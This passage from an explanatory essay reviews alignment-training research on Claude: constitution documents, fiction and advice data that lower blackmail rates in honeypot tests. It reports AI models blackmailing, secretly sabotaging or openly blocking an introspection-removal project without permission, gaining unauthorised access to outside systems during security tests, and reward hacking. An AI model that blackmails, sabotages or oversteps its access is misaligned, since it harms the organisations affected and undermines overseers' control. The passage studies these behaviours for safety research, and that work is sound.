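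Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This is a large benefit from a small addition, if the rest of the corpus was close to its full size. But Kutasov and colleagues do not know which feature of the stories matters. Psychological health may be important, or any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well. An experimenter could compare the original stories with others of the same length in which the AI behaves equally well but the narrator never describes its thoughts.

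In Tice and colleagues' experiments, fiction about a virtuous AI had much less effect than documents based on the test questions. Anthropic got a better result with fiction, possibly because its models were more capable or because its stories explain the character's decisions at length. A story for Tern could show the assistant noticing the engraver's impatience, being tempted to give an easy answer and remembering that someone will carve the date in stone.

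### Knowing the constitution and following it

To check whether models were only reciting the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues compared several that had trained on different mixtures and amounts of documents and then received the same general chat training. Recalling more facts about the constitution correlated strongly with giving better answers to open-ended questions about values and with blackmailing less.

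This is encouraging, but the models differed in how much text they had trained on. More documents could improve recall and conduct separately, without either affecting the other. To test whether recall matters for conduct, an experimenter could train a model intensively on questions about the constitution's contents, without any reasons or stories, and see whether it blackmails less.

Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving scores on open-ended questions, and they cannot explain why. This hints that a model can get better at recalling facts about its intended character without behaving more consistently with it. The early Gemini models are a clearer example, since they could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. A high recall score is therefore a useful sign that the documents have had some effect,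 but a developer still needs to measure behaviour directly.

### The same content as documents and as chats

Documents and conversations usually differ in content as well as format, so to compare the formats, Kutasov and colleagues converted each set of documents into chats. For each document, Claude wrote a user's question that a lightly reworded version of the document could reasonably answer. The researchers then trained separate models on the documents and on the chats.

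The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and did better on a hallucination test. This held across several framings of the content, such as what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and what Claude tends to be like in practice. The two formats were much closer on open-ended questions, with documents perhaps slightly ahead.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while chat training mostly teaches it how to use what it has already learned. If the assistant in a training chat confidently states facts that are new to the model, the model might therefore learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about this subject, instead of learning that the facts are true.

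Kutasov and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues in support, but in that study training on conversations worked less well than training on documents only when the model trained on the assistant's words alone. That is the usual method, and if Kutasov and colleagues also used it, the two studies' results are consistent.

If so, the advantage of documents comes partly from which words count towards the training loss. A developer could get much of that advantage from chats by counting the user's words too.

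It is less obvious why this would help in Anthropic's case. Nearly all the content of a converted document is in the assistant's reply, so counting the user's question adds little information about the constitution. It might still change how the model treats the text, because a conversation is more like any other transcript on the web when the model has to predict both speakers. Training it to predict only the assistant is closer to practice in what the assistant should say, and may carry a greater risk of teaching it to make things up.

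The difference could also have other causes. Slocum and colleagues planted false facts in a model that had already had its chat training. Anthropic's document training normally starts from a base model, which has been trained on far more documents than chats, and its documents described Claude's character. Most of this could be settled by training separate copies of one base model on the documents, on the chats with both speakers' text counted in the loss, and on the chats with only the assistant's text counted.

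These chats also differ from demonstrations of good conduct, because the assistant states its values without having to act on them. The comparison tests which format is best for a description and leaves open whether descriptions work better than demonstrations.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues tested demonstrations in separate experiments. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations similar to the honeypots, collected its replies, and kept about 10,000 in which it did not misbehave. Training Sonnet 4 on these replies had surprisingly little effect, even though the situations closely resembled the tests.

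The researchers then generated replies with an additional system prompt, which told the model to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty and avoid deception. They removed this prompt before training. In the new replies, the model again declined the harmful action, but it discussed its ethics and values more often.

| Added training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour in three honeypots |
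|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Plain refusals in similar situations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More refusals of this kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is strong evidence that a correct action alone is a poor demonstration. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their examples suggest that the two sets of replies also differed in what the assistant planned to do. In a reply written without the added prompt, an AI that inspects ships lists a rival system's dangerous failures, then declines to sabotage it. In a reply written with the prompt, another AI declines to falsify performance data, then plans to document the unfair comparison and raise it through proper channels. A model trained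 on replies like the second learns a legitimate way to respond as well as a reason to avoid the harmful one.

The advice in the last row was much less like the tests. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. For example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks, declines to choose a threshold and suggests bringing in the people responsible for operations.

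Most of the benefit depended on the last step in producing this dataset, in which Claude rewrote each reply using the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the users' messages, made no clear difference.

After training on the advice, Sonnet 4 worked through five options in the scenario with Kyle, including blackmail, and accepted being wiped because the company had made the decision legitimately. The dilemmas in the advice were always other people's, so the model had to apply that reasoning to its own. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of behaviour. Training on imitations of the honeypots had not improved scores on that assessment.

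Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the wider assessment matters. Anthropic trained it on imitations of the honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to almost zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included the newer methods. Similarly, a developer who trained Tern on hundreds of impatient engravers might see it score perfectly with engravers but learn little about what it would do with a doctor.

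The advice and the constitution documents were tested on different starting models, so their results aren't directly comparable, although the advice seems far more efficient. The advice improved Sonnet 4, which already had Anthropic's full safety training and misbehaved in 22% of tests. The documents were used to train a base model that then received only general chat training. They took over 300 million tokens and still left blackmail at 19% or more. Kutasov and colleagues found that the methods' benefits add up, so Anthropic uses them together.

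### "Claude" and "you"

The model answered open-ended questions differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. They interpret this as a sign that the model had not fully taken on Claude's character. The difference remained when the later chat training included high-quality replies in line with the constitution, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5.

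Part of the gap may come from how the documents were worded. The instructions for revising them required them to discuss Claude as a third party would, except in quotations and example conversations. A question about "Claude" therefore resembles the training text more closely than a question about "you" does. As with the invented biographies, training may have raised the probability of the answer more when the question says "Claude" than when it says "you".

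This problem differs from failing to identify with the character and would be simpler to fix. If wording is the cause, adding documents that address Claude as "you" should close much of the gap. But if the model treats Claude as a character it only sometimes plays, those documents might teach it another fact about Claude without changing how it answers for itself.

The name test suggests that this matters for conduct too. Companies that build products on a language model often give it a new name. If Tern has learned its values as facts about Tern, it may apply them less reliably when a bank renames it "Penny". Earlier experiments gave developers reasons to name Tern in the documents, but this is a reason to also include documents about well-behaved AI systems with other names, as Anthropic did with its stories.

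### Reinforcement learning after the documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefits survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. The first had only general chat and agent training. The other three trained on constitution documents first, and then each had different chat training. One used the same general mixture, one used high-quality replies focused on avoiding harm, and one used answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in situations designed to teach harmlessness.

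The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout. They misbehaved less and more often did something admirable, both in the honeypots and in the wider assessment. Unlike OpenAI's model, every version was rewarded for good conduct, so the experiment shows that documents and this kind of training can work together.

The experiment also did not test rewards that favour misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack where training encourages it. Khursheed and colleagues found that models broke the rules in their constitutions once doing so earned rewards, which supports that caution.

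Broader reinforcement learning also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary conversations about harmful requests. Behaviour in the honeypots improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task and a human user was always present. In the earlier formula, the tools may have raised g by making an agent's situation look more like one that safety training covers.

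### New tests, real incidents and METR's review

Kutasov and colleagues report that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original tests. Training on documents cannot fully explain this result, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 trained on imitations of the honeypots. Later models may also have read about the scenario during pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations, that they lack systematic evidence on larger models, and that other developers may get different results.

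In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models in new situations. In one, an AI company plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. An AI research agent has objected on welfare grounds, but the project lead is going ahead. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 runs. No Claude model did so, but several blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team. Opus 4.5 did this in 8 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13.

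Anthropic tells Claude in its constitution not to deceive the people it works for or secretly sabotage their work, so the openness is what Anthropic would want. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, which come from other developers, also intervened openly, in 7 and 8 runs respectively, and never secretly. Openness in this test is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's documents shaped Claude's behaviour. The rates also don't rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by searching for failures, especially in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

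Claude has also misbehaved outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models, including an early version of Opus 4.6, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three of these cases and a similar one from the UK AI Security Institute's testing. In it, Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

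These incidents can't show whether document training failed, because there was no comparison with a model trained without it. But they involve a different risk from the one in the blackmail test, since a model that accepts being shut down might still go too far to finish a task.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's rating had risen from "very low" to "low". That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training and safeguards.

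The reviewers found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reliably detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it included no new tests of Claude's behaviour. Still, if the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, that reason will weaken as they become more capable, even if they continue to pass the blackmail test.
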